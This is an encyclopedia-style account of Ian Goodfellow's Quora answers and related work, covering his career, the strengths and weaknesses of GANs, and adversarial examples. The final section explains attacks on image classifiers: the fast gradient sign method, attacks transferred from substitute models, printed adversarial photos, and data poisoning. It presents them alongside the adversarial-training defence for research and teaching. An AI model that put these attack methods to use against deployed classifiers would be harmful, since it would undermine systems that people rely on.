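# Ian Goodfellow's Quora answers on adversarial examples, GANs and AI risk (2016–2017)

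## The Quora sessions, what survives of them, and Goodfellow's answers on research careers

Ian Goodfellow is an American machine learning researcher, best known for inventing generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes artificial samples, such as pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Goodfellow also did early work on adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to make a model make mistakes, and he wrote the textbook *Deep Learning* with his doctoral supervisors, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. In 2016 and 2017 he answered questions from the public on Quora, a question-and-answer website.

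Goodfellow changed employers twice around this time. He had joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, after his doctorate at the Université de Montréal. In 2016 he left for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, according to the speaker biography for his invited talk *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016) at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He was back at Google Brain by 30 May 2017, when the title slide of his Stanford lecture, also titled *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2017), listed him as a staff research scientist there.

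### Training a neural network

Both GANs and adversarial examples depend on the way a neural network learns. A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, often one that turns negative values into zero. In a classifier, which assigns an input to one of several categories, the last layer produces a score for each category.

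The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. Training corrects them with examples whose right answers are known. The computer runs some examples through the network and calculates a single number, J, that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. It then calculates the gradient of J: for every weight, the direction and rate at which the error would change if that weight moved slightly. (The usual procedure works backwards from the last layer, hence its name, backpropagation.) Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In the notation of lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the rule is

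w ← w − η∇J

where ∇J is the gradient and η sets the size of the step.

A model with one weight shows how the rule works. Suppose it predicts w times x, the weight w is 1, and the training example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 6. The prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Training a large network repeats this step many thousands of times and updates millions of weights each time.

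The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels when the weights are held fixed, and an attacker can use that gradient to alter a picture until the model makes a mistake. A GAN applies the calculation to two networks with conflicting objectives.

### Quora Sessions and the surviving answers

A Quora Session was a scheduled event in which one guest answered the public's questions in writing. The data science site KDnuggets likened it to a Reddit "AMA" ("ask me anything") in its *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview*. LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, held his session on 28 July 2016. The questions ranged from recent breakthroughs to the limits of deep learning and how to study the subject alone. LeCun mentioned Goodfellow's work twice, calling GANs and their variants the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years and listing the *Deep Learning*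 textbook for self-study.

Some guests kept their own records. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence held a Session in March of the same year and reprinted his answers on his site, each with a link to the original question (Lawrence, 2016, *Quora session*).

No such archive of Goodfellow's answers has surfaced. Four of them survive as copies on other sites:

| Subject | Form of the copy | Date |
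|---|---|---|
| His path into machine learning | English repost on HuffPost | None; he was at OpenAI |
| Advantages of GANs over other generative models | Chinese translation | By 26 February 2017 |
| Pros and cons of GANs | Chinese translation | By 26 February 2017 |
| Whether Jürgen Schmidhuber could claim credit for GANs | English quotation on Stack Exchange | 21 March 2017 |

The translation of the two GAN answers is in CreateAMind (2018), a republished blog post titled *火热的生成对抗网络(GAN),你究竟好在哪里* (roughly, "What is so good about GANs?"). The quotation about Schmidhuber, a researcher who had proposed a related method in the early 1990s, is in a thread on the question site Stack Exchange. No copy of a Quora answer by Goodfellow on adversarial examples, security or AI risk has surfaced. His views on those subjects are known from papers, blog posts, talks and interviews.

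None of the copies of the four answers mentions a Session, so it is unclear whether any came from one. The dates suggest that he did not write them all in one sitting. His second GAN answer pointed readers to a class he had taught at Berkeley, and a Tencent Cloud page listing his talks dates a guest lecture on GANs at Berkeley to October 2016. He probably wrote that answer between then and late February. He answered the question about Schmidhuber about three weeks after the translation appeared. It seems more likely that he answered questions when they concerned him than that he was a guest at a scheduled event, although the career answer may still have come from a Session. The number and dates of any Sessions he held remain unknown.

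HuffPost's copy of the career answer could also lead readers to credit Goodfellow with answers that may not be his. It ends with links to three more Quora questions: how Google Research, Facebook's AI laboratory and OpenAI compare as places to work, which non-obvious applications of AI will be huge, and whether to enter industry or do a PhD. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman answered the one about applications, as HuffPost's repost, *What are some non-obvious applications of AI that will be huge?*, shows. Nothing shows who answered the other two.

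Goodfellow spoke in person at Quora in Mountain View, California, in 2016, and the list of talks gives the title as "Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training". The list runs from newest to oldest and places this talk just before one at the San Francisco AI Meetup. Goodfellow's slides for the Meetup talk, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), are dated 18 August. "Adversarial training" here means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. LeCun used the same phrase for GANs in his Session a few weeks earlier or later.

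### His path into machine learning

The career question covered how Goodfellow came to learn machine learning, which books he enjoyed and what the blind alleys were. In *What was your path toward learning ML?*, he wrote mostly about the blind alleys. At school he had invented a language with a phonetic alphabet and taken creative writing classes. He didn't much want to go to university, but he went because his parents would pay for that and nothing else. He chose Stanford partly because it let students put off choosing a major and interrupt their degrees.

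In his first year at Stanford, Goodfellow hated the introductory programming classes, mostly in C++, because he couldn't see why a program with a bug behaved as it did. He also took psychology and cognitive science to learn how the brain works, but they weren't concrete enough for him. He left for Scotland with two friends to try to become a writer. He applied for jobs in forestry, factories and fast food but got none, which he blamed partly on employers mistaking a foreign student for a protester because of a nearby G7 summit (presumably Gleneagles in July 2005, by then a G8). When his savings ran out, he went back to Stanford.

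He then tried neuroscience, hoping it would be more technical than psychology, and took a more advanced programming class to help with experiments. The teacher, Jerry Cain, explained programs down to the machine instructions that C code produces. This cleared up the mystery that had put Goodfellow off in his first year, and he wrote that he had never since felt limited by his programming ability.

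Goodfellow next interned at the US National Institutes of Health, in 2006 according to his *Spotlight on our Alumni* interview with Mila, the Montreal AI institute that grew out of his old laboratory. The work used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which influences electrical activity in the brain through magnetic fields outside the skull. He found it exciting to stimulate the first brain, but tedious to repeat the same procedure on dozens more people to reach statistical significance. He preferred analysing the data, with algorithms that separated mixed signals in brain recordings or recognised when the motor cortex was planning an arm movement.

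Back at Stanford, Goodfellow was close to declaring a major in biomedical computation. Cain, hearing how much he had enjoyed the data analysis, insisted that he take Andrew Ng's introduction to AI. Goodfellow was sceptical because the only AI he knew was the kind that controls video game characters. A single lecture on the bias-variance decomposition for linear regression changed his mind.

Linear regression fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data. Imagine drawing many training samples from the same source and fitting a separate line to each. At any given point the predictions will scatter around their average, and the expected squared error on a new observation there splits exactly into three terms:

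expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions vary from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. Rigid models tend to have high bias and flexible models tend to have high variance, which is why a model that fits its training data more closely can predict new data worse. Goodfellow did not explain in the answer why this lecture in particular won him over. In a conversation with Ng, transcribed in insideHPC's *Heroes of Deep Learning* (2017), he contrasted it with the hand-written rules of game AI and said it made him realise "this is a real science". He declared computer science as his major, and Ng invited him to work on the Stanford AI Robot.

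Before his doctorate, he was still torn between studying neuroscience with Bruno Olshausen and machine learning with Bengio. He chose machine learning because he felt that this was the right moment in history to study it.

His two favourite books were Chris Bishop's and Daphne Koller's. He had taken Ng's machine learning class with weak linear algebra and vector calculus, and had trouble following much of it. He picked up what he had missed by reading Bishop's book very slowly over a summer. Koller's book introduced him to thinking in probabilities and prepared him to study Boltzmann machines, an older kind of generative model, as a graduate student.

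His other accounts agree with the Quora answer in outline but differ in places. He told Ng about a turning point that the Quora answer leaves out. A friend, Ethan Dreyfuss, became interested in Geoffrey Hinton's work on deep networks, and over a winter break the two built a machine with a graphics processor to train such networks. He told Mila that he was not fully committed to AI research until then, and that accepting Bengio's offer was "a very easy decision", whereas on Quora he described the choice of doctorate as hard. The Quora answer is the earlier account, so it is probably the better guide to how undecided he was. He also told Mila that he read about AI as a teenager and worried about its misuse, which the Quora answer does not mention.

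### Advice on entering the field

The Quora answer gives advice only by implication. Goodfellow made progress when he understood a subject down to its lowest level, and he filled gaps in his mathematics by reading slowly after taking the class that required it. He also paid attention to which part of a job he enjoyed, and took a course he doubted because he trusted the person recommending it. Like any successful person's life story, his is limited as guidance because others may have explored as widely and never reached a laboratory. Goodfellow acknowledged that his parents' money made this exploration possible.

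In interviews he gave advice directly, mostly about the basics. In *Interview with Deep Learning Researcher and the GANfather Dr. Ian Goodfellow*, Bhutani asked what a beginner who dreamed of working at Google should do. Goodfellow named programming, debugging, linear algebra and probability, and said that advanced projects demand excellence in these far more than exotic knowledge. That day he was tracking down a memory leak that stopped one of his experiments from running. As a student he had often asked Ng for advice and always heard the same thing, which bored him because he had hoped to be told to study hyperreal numbers, but years later he thought Ng had been right.

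He also advised beginners to build something, starting with a project that reproduces a result known to work, such as a classifier for a standard set of small images. If a novel project fails, a beginner cannot tell whether the idea was bad or whether they misunderstood something already known. In his answer to Ng, he suggested working on a project while reading the textbook. A field biologist, for example, might train a network to identify birds.

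Goodfellow told Ng that a PhD was no longer required. Good code on GitHub could attract attention by itself, and he had first noticed many of the people he hired or recruited at OpenAI and Google through software they had released. Papers helped too, he said, but a useful program usually takes less time to finish than a real contribution to the literature. Lawrence had given different advice in his Session a year earlier. He distinguished using machine learning from creating it, and said that creating it well in the international research community takes strong mathematical foundations, followed by a PhD under a supervisor who knows that community.

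Lawrence and Goodfellow disagreed partly because Lawrence was thinking about how someone becomes a researcher, while Goodfellow was describing how he found people to hire. Goodfellow's account is little evidence of how many good programmers published code and heard from nobody. He was more careful in his answer to Bhutani, saying that expertise is necessary and that a PhD is one way to get it, as is any job that leaves enough time and freedom to learn.

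His own best-known result supports both sides. He told Bhutani that he made the first GAN in about an hour because he could copy most of it from an image classifier he and his colleagues had already written, using software libraries they had worked on for years, which is a strong argument for good code. But he had done much of that work in Bengio's laboratory. He also told Mila that he had the idea about two weeks before a conference deadline, and that a large group of friends in the laboratory had to drop everything else to run the experiments and finish the proofs in time.

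## What Goodfellow said for and against generative adversarial networks

In his two Quora answers on GANs, Goodfellow compared them with other generative models and weighed their pros and cons. CreateAMind's Chinese translation of the English answers, first posted on the website Zhihu, contains errors, such as turning a remark about probability into one about network weights. Goodfellow discussed much of the same material in English in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the written version of a December 2016 talk, so the tutorial helps to show what he probably meant.

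### How the game works

A generative model learns how probable each possible example is in its training data, and produces new examples accordingly. In a GAN, the generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x, real or generated, and outputs the probability D(x) that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined the game by one quantity:

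V(D, G) = E_data[ln D(x)] + E_z[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

E_data is the average over real examples and E_z is the average over the generator's random inputs. V is high when the discriminator gives real examples a high probability and generated ones a low probability. Training changes D to raise V and G to lower it. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

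where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the probabilities of x in the real data and in the generator's output.

Suppose the only possible examples are A and B, and A makes up 75% of the data but 25% of the generator's output. The best discriminator gives A a 0.75 probability of being real and B 0.25, so V is 2 × (0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or about −1.125. If the generator shifts to producing A half the time, the highest V any discriminator can reach falls to about −1.319. Once the generator matches the data, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, and V is −ln 4, or about −1.386. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that V for the best discriminator can't fall below this value, and reaches it only when the match is perfect. The match is also a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

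Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so the discriminator has to learn from samples. Each training step takes a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones, and updates both networks by gradient descent. The generator never receives a real picture and learns only from the discriminator's gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the picture look more real.

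Early in training this gradient almost vanishes, because the fakes are easy to spot. If D gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, the gradient of ln(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score has size 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to raise ln D(G(z)) instead, which makes the size 0.99 in the same case.

### Better and faster samples

Goodfellow's first claim on Quora was that GANs seemed to produce better samples than any other method. He compared them in particular with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress each example into a short code and rebuild it from that code. The exact probability that a VAE assigns to its training data is too hard to compute, so training raises a lower bound on it instead. In CreateAMind's translation, Goodfellow suggested that this was why VAE pictures were blurrier.

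Goodfellow was less sure of the cause in the tutorial. Many people, himself included, had thought that GANs made sharp pictures because of the measure of difference they minimise. But GANs trained to maximise likelihood, as VAEs approximately do, still made sharp pictures. He concluded that the reason was "not entirely clear". He thought it might lie in the kind of approximation each method makes, which would fit the Quora answer.

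He also said it was a subjective opinion that GANs produced better samples, because nobody had a good way to measure quality. The original experiments didn't settle the question either. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues estimated a log-likelihood of 225 for their GAN and 214 for the best rival (higher is better), but on faces the GAN scored 2057 and a stacked autoencoder scored 2110. They warned that these estimates were unreliable and claimed only that their samples were competitive.

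According to the translation, Goodfellow wrote that GANs trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, had learned to draw dogs that could pass for real. This probably overstates what he wrote. In the tutorial, he said that few of the ImageNet pictures generated by one of the better GANs were recognisable as any particular category, and he showed generated animals with the wrong number of body parts.

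The claim about speed was better supported. PixelRNN, which makes images, and WaveNet, which makes sound, are fully visible belief networks. They predict each pixel or sound value from all the earlier ones, so they must generate a sample one value at a time, whereas a GAN produces the whole sample at once. WaveNet needed two minutes of computing for one second of audio, according to Goodfellow's tutorial slides, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2016). The person who asked about pros and cons also asked whether GANs could generate audio, but the translated answer discusses audio only when comparing GANs with WaveNet.

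GANs also avoid a source of slowness in Boltzmann machines. A Boltzmann machine assigns an energy to every possible picture, and turning energies into probabilities requires a sum over all possible pictures, called the partition function. That sum is far too large to compute, so researchers estimate it with a Markov chain, a procedure that repeatedly changes a sample at random until it settles into the right distribution. Generating a picture also requires a Markov chain. These chains can be very slow, and there is no clear test of whether one has settled.

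Goodfellow's own lab had also developed the generative stochastic network, which learns to perform one step of such a chain but must still repeat that step, whereas a GAN needs no chain. Goodfellow acknowledged the common complaint that GANs were unstable to train, but said that Boltzmann machines were much worse and had never scaled up to ImageNet. In a November interview, Bauman's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), he recalled that on the first night the first GAN produced recognisable digits in two minutes, while getting them from Boltzmann machines had been a long struggle.

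### Fewer restrictions, and a claim of exactness

Nonlinear ICA models such as NICE and Real NVP, another alternative to GANs, turn random numbers into a picture through an invertible function. Researchers can run the function backwards to calculate exactly how probable any picture is. But the model needs exactly as many random inputs as the picture has values, and every layer must be invertible. A GAN's generator can be any differentiable function with any number of inputs.

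Later evidence suggests that this freedom mattered. In *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks*, Odena (2019) compared two models of celebrity faces. Glow, a successor to Real NVP, made pictures 256 pixels wide with about 200 million parameters, and took two weeks to train on 40 graphics processors. A GAN made pictures 1,024 pixels wide with 46 million parameters, and took four days to train on 8 processors. Odena acknowledged that the two differ in other ways, so invertibility may not explain the whole gap.

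Goodfellow also counted it as an advantage that a GAN can generate points only on a thin surface close to the data, whereas other methods had to give at least some probability to every possible picture. The drawback, according to Odena, is that GANs seem to leave out substantial parts of the real distribution, giving zero probability to some genuine examples. That may not matter to someone who wants attractive pictures, but it makes GANs a poor choice for estimating how likely something is.

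Goodfellow's strongest theoretical claim was that GANs are asymptotically consistent, meaning that with enough data and a good enough discriminator, the generator recovers the true distribution exactly. He said VAEs are biased because they optimise a bound. The proof for GANs assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, and that training adjusts the generated probabilities directly. Real training instead adjusts the weights of a finite network, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee did not extend to their networks.

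The contrast with VAEs was also less sharp than the Quora answers suggest. Some researchers conjectured that sufficiently flexible VAEs are consistent too, and in the tutorial Goodfellow said only that nobody had proved it. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) showed that a mixture of finitely many generators can come close to an equilibrium in which the discriminators do little better than guess. But fooling a limited set of discriminators is easier than matching the data, so this doesn't show that GANs recover the data distribution exactly.

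### Learning from few labels

The last advantage was in training classifiers. Goodfellow recommended GANs for people who had few labelled examples, which are expensive. The discriminator gets one output for each real category and one more for fakes. An unlabelled photograph is still useful for training because it must belong to one of the real categories.

He told Quora readers that they could use his team's code unchanged, and that he had recently used it himself for a privacy paper with Google Brain. According to his slides, the team's GAN had an error rate of 8.1% with 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers, about half the 16.6% of the best rival listed. On handwritten digits with 100 labels, it made 93 mistakes to a rival's 96, a difference smaller than the variation between its own runs.

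### The drawbacks he listed

Goodfellow gave three drawbacks of GANs. The first was that training one means finding a Nash equilibrium, which gradient descent only sometimes does. He knew of no good algorithm for finding one, and considered GANs less stable to train than VAEs or PixelRNN.

A game from his tutorial shows the difficulty. One player controls x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If they start at x = 1, y = 0 and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, the first step moves them to x = 1, y = 0.1. Each step takes them about 0.5% further from the equilibrium, so they spiral outward. With infinitely small steps, they would circle the equilibrium forever.

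Later research partly confirmed his worry. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* proved that the original kind of GAN converges to equilibrium under certain conditions if it starts close enough. But *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* tested two kinds of GAN on three datasets and found evidence that the usual training methods do not reach even a local Nash equilibrium. GAN pictures still improved rapidly, so a generator evidently doesn't need an equilibrium to be useful, though the argument that it can recover the data distribution exactly does depend on one.

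The second drawback was that GANs have trouble with discrete data such as text. A generator can learn from the instruction to make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no slightly different version of a word. Goodfellow listed three possible solutions in the tutorial, including reinforcement learning and generating continuous codes that a program then converts into words. Two years later, Odena still found images clearly the easiest domain for GANs. The standard way to generate text became predicting one word or word fragment after another, an approach Goodfellow had contrasted with GANs as slow. Most of today's large language models work this way.

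The third drawback Goodfellow named was that a GAN cannot easily infer one pixel from another. It only generates all the pixels together, whereas a user of a Boltzmann machine can fix the known pixels and repeatedly resample the missing ones. He suggested BiGAN, a variant with an extra network that maps a given picture back to the random input that would have produced it. This limitation proved the least serious of the three, because researchers can train a GAN specifically to fill gaps. Odena listed filling in missing parts of images among the tasks that suit GANs.

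### Mode collapse

Neither translated answer mentions mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output, such as several views of the same dog. The 2014 paper had warned of it under the name "the Helvetica scenario", and in the tutorial Goodfellow called it probably the most important problem with GANs for researchers to address. He regarded it as a form of failure to reach equilibrium, so the first drawback he listed covers its cause. But someone who read only the Quora answers would not learn that a GAN can make convincing pictures and still miss most of the variety in its data.

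In the example with A and B, when the discriminator gives A a 0.75 probability of being real and B only 0.25, the generator's best response is to produce only A. The best discriminator then gives A a probability of about 0.43 and B a probability of 1, since every B is now real. The generator now does best by producing only B, and the cycle starts again. The right mixture of A and B would end the cycle, but a generator that responds fully to each new discriminator never produces it.

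Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, largely solved the problem on a standard test. Their discriminator scores each fake relative to a real example, so the generator can't succeed by pushing all its fakes just past a single dividing line. They also penalised steep gradients in the discriminator on both real and fake pictures, which kept training stable. On a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, their GAN produced all 1,000, while a GAN trained with the original objective and the same penalties produced 693. They proved that training converges if it starts near the equilibrium, but had no such proof for training from scratch.

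### GANs and diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the leading method for generating images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Training uses a single network with a fixed task, so it doesn't require finding an equilibrium between competing networks.

GANs can still compete on some benchmarks. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated pictures; lower is better. Huang and colleagues' GAN scored 2.75 on a face dataset, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, and compared well with diffusion models on several datasets. In *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), a GAN called StyleSwin had the best FID of the models tested on celebrity faces, but its pictures were less varied than those of the paper's own method. None of these tests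 involved written prompts, which are how most people now use image generators.

The speed advantage that Goodfellow described still holds against ordinary diffusion models. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) measured an FID (lower is better) of 186 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with one step and 20 with 25 steps. But other models can now also generate good pictures in one step. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) introduced one that scored 1.29 on ImageNet, better than most diffusion models that take up to 250 steps.

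Goodfellow now describes GANs as superseded. He told Bauman that when he first proposed the idea, his fellow students objected that training one neural network was hard enough without training a second one inside the process. He called this a fair objection and said it was much of the reason GANs are no longer the state of the art. Simpler methods had replaced them, but nobody knew of a great alternative in 2014. He was more surprised that GANs had stayed popular for at least five years, and pointed out that many image generators still use a discriminator as one part of their training.

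## Adversarial examples and the security of machine learning

No Quora answer by Goodfellow on adversarial examples survives, but he wrote about them for general readers in the same period. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for KDnuggets, he corrected eight common beliefs about them. He also started a blog with Nicolas Papernot, a security researcher at Penn State. In *Breaking things is easy* (December 2016), they surveyed the known attacks, and in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* they asked why so few defences worked. They named the blog after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language. Goodfellow thought that classifiers, too, often got the right answer for the wrong reason.

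### What counts as an adversarial example

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and others that drew deep learning researchers' attention to the problem. Battista Biggio and others had published similar attacks earlier that year. The term originally meant a real input with a very small change. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow preferred a broader definition from an OpenAI blog post, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker deliberately designs to make a model make a mistake. The post also presented the subject as a way to begin working on AI safety.

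An attacker doesn't need to start from an ordinary picture or keep the change small to make an adversarial example. Goodfellow counted his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading model tagged only as "material". An input that fails to fool the model also counts, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. He measured mistakes against the truth rather than human perception, because people fall for optical illusions.

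Unlike ordinary errors, adversarial examples are intended by an attacker, so average accuracy is a poor guide to security. A model may be right on 99.9% of ordinary inputs, but an attacker who finds one mistake can send the same input every time.

Attackers can also corrupt a model's training data, which is called poisoning. Papernot and Goodfellow illustrated this with Professor Moriarty, who arranges for Sherlock Holmes to receive a distinctive pair of boots, waits until the police associate them with Holmes, and then commits a crime wearing an identical pair. In model theft, the attacker sends a model many inputs and trains a copy on the outputs. Privacy attacks try to recover training data, such as patients' medical records, or to find out whether the data included a particular person's record.

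The word "adversarial" in "GAN" refers to the training process, in which the generator learns to fool the discriminator, and not to an attack. An adversarial example is usually made to attack a model that has already been trained.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a picture has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.01. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0005, but together they lower it by 5. If the score starts at +2, it falls to −3, and confidence in the right category, calculated with the usual formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), drops from 88% to 5%.

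Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by about 0.05, which leaves the confidence between 87% and 89%. With four times as many inputs, the attacker's changes would move the score four times as far, but random changes would move it only about twice as far. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still be easy to attack.

Neural networks are not linear, and some researchers had blamed adversarial examples on their extreme non-linearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too linear. Designers choose units that behave like straight lines over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. If a network is roughly linear around a given picture, an attacker can treat it like the classifier above and use the gradient in place of the weights:

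x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original picture and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the error J with respect to its pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the error. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one backward pass through the network. On a linear classifier with two categories, it finds the most damaging change exactly.

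In the best-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a network classified a photo as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Changing each pixel by about the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record made the network classify the photo as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. People could still read the altered digits. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong, and a maxout neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, another network got 87.15% wrong with ε = 0.1.

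### Is linearity the cause?

The success of an attack that needs so little computation supports the linear explanation, but the attack would also work on a network that was vulnerable for other reasons. Moving a picture steadily along the attack direction gave more direct evidence. The network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and its wrong answers covered a wide range instead of small pockets. Linear models also become more confident as inputs move further from the training data, and the maxout network showed the same fault when Goodfellow and colleagues gave it random noise. It classified more than 98% of the noise samples as digits with over 50% confidence.

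Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a much less linear model, the radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a learned point. It still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the team could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data. They concluded that models had become vulnerable to adversarial examples because they were designed to be easy to train.

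Two other possible explanations did badly when tested. One generative model had an error rate of 97.5% on adversarial examples, although some people had thought such models would resist attack because they learn what real data look like. A group of twelve networks got 91.1% of the examples wrong, which counts against the idea that each network has its own quirks that would average out across several.

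Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed the main rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that pictures contain faint patterns that help to predict the category, although people don't notice them and a small change can reverse them. A model trained only for accuracy uses these patterns along with the obvious ones. To test this, they altered pictures slightly until a classifier put them in the wrong category, such as classifying a dog as a cat. They then gave each picture that wrong category as its label and trained a new classifier on these pictures alone. It did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels, which it could hardly have done if the alterations had been meaningless.

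The two explanations are partly compatible. Linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes add up, and fragile patterns explain why separately trained models are sensitive to the same changes. But they suggest different remedies. If linearity is the main cause, a better kind of network might solve the problem without reducing accuracy. If the fragile patterns are useful, a model that ignores them will probably be somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

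In a question-and-answer session from 2018 or later, which Tencent Cloud published in Chinese translation, Goodfellow still thought that current artificial neurons made robustness difficult. But he had come to think that making image classification secure would require rethinking the whole strategy as well as the model.

### Attacking a model without seeing it

An adversarial example made for one model often fools others, a property called transferability. An attacker without access to the target model's weights can therefore train their own model, attack it with the fast gradient sign method, and use the resulting examples against the target.

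Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples transferred between models because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. They made adversarial digits for the maxout network and tested them on two simpler models, a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. These results fit the linear explanation, although the researchers acknowledged that this explanation did not account for every shared mistake.

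An attacker can improve the chances of fooling a model by querying it and training a substitute to imitate its outputs. In slides from September 2016, Goodfellow listed cloud machine learning services from Amazon, Google and MetaMind among the systems fooled by examples transferred from other models. An attacker who cannot query the target can design pictures to fool several models at once. Goodfellow cited an experiment by Liu and others in which pictures designed to fool four networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less.

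### Printed photographs

These attacks gave the altered file directly to the model, but a robot or a security camera gets its images through a lens. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio tested whether the changes would survive printing and photography. They printed ordinary and adversarial pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photos automatically and gave them to Inception v3, a standard image classifier. They used normal indoor lighting and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, without controlling the angle or distance precisely.

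They compared three attacks. The fast method was the single step described above. The basic iterative method took many small steps and recalculated the gradient each time. The least-likely-class method also took small steps, but towards the category the model considered least likely, so the model might label a dog as an aeroplane. The table shows how often the model's first choice was right when each pixel could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each row comes from 102 randomly chosen pictures.

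| Attack | Ordinary pictures, photographed | Adversarial pictures, original file | Adversarial pictures, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The fast attack was the weakest on the original files but remained the most effective after photography, probably because the other methods relied on subtler changes that printing and photography destroyed. The model misclassified almost two thirds of the photographs of fast adversarial pictures. It also misclassified a fifth of the photographs of unaltered pictures, so the attack did not cause all of those errors. An attacker who could choose which pictures to use did much better. When Kurakin and colleagues selected pictures on which the fast attack had already worked with high confidence, accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1%.

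The attacker in these tests knew the model's weights. Kurakin and colleagues also fooled a phone app that used a different model, but only as a demonstration with a few pictures. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concluded that the printed pictures seemed to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera.

When *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment, printing destroyed the changes made by ordinary digital attacks, and the model classified the photographs correctly. But when the attack calculated the error from the photographed picture instead of the digital file, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Kurakin and colleagues had expected attacks that accounted for the camera to do better. Their surprising result, that simple attacks survive without accounting for it, seems to depend on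 the equipment and the model.

### Training on adversarial examples

Goodfellow's main defence was adversarial training. At each step, the computer makes adversarial versions of the current training examples, and the model learns to give them the same labels as the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two kinds of example equal weight:

total error = 0.5 × J(x) + 0.5 × J(x_adv)

The attack has to be fast to compute because the computer must repeat it throughout training. The method Szegedy and others used in 2013 was too slow for this, which is one reason the fast gradient sign method mattered.

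On the handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. As in the worked example, random changes mostly cancel out, so they teach the model little about the worst case. Adversarial training also reduced a large network's error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.782%, which matched the best published result for models given no information about how the pixels were arranged.

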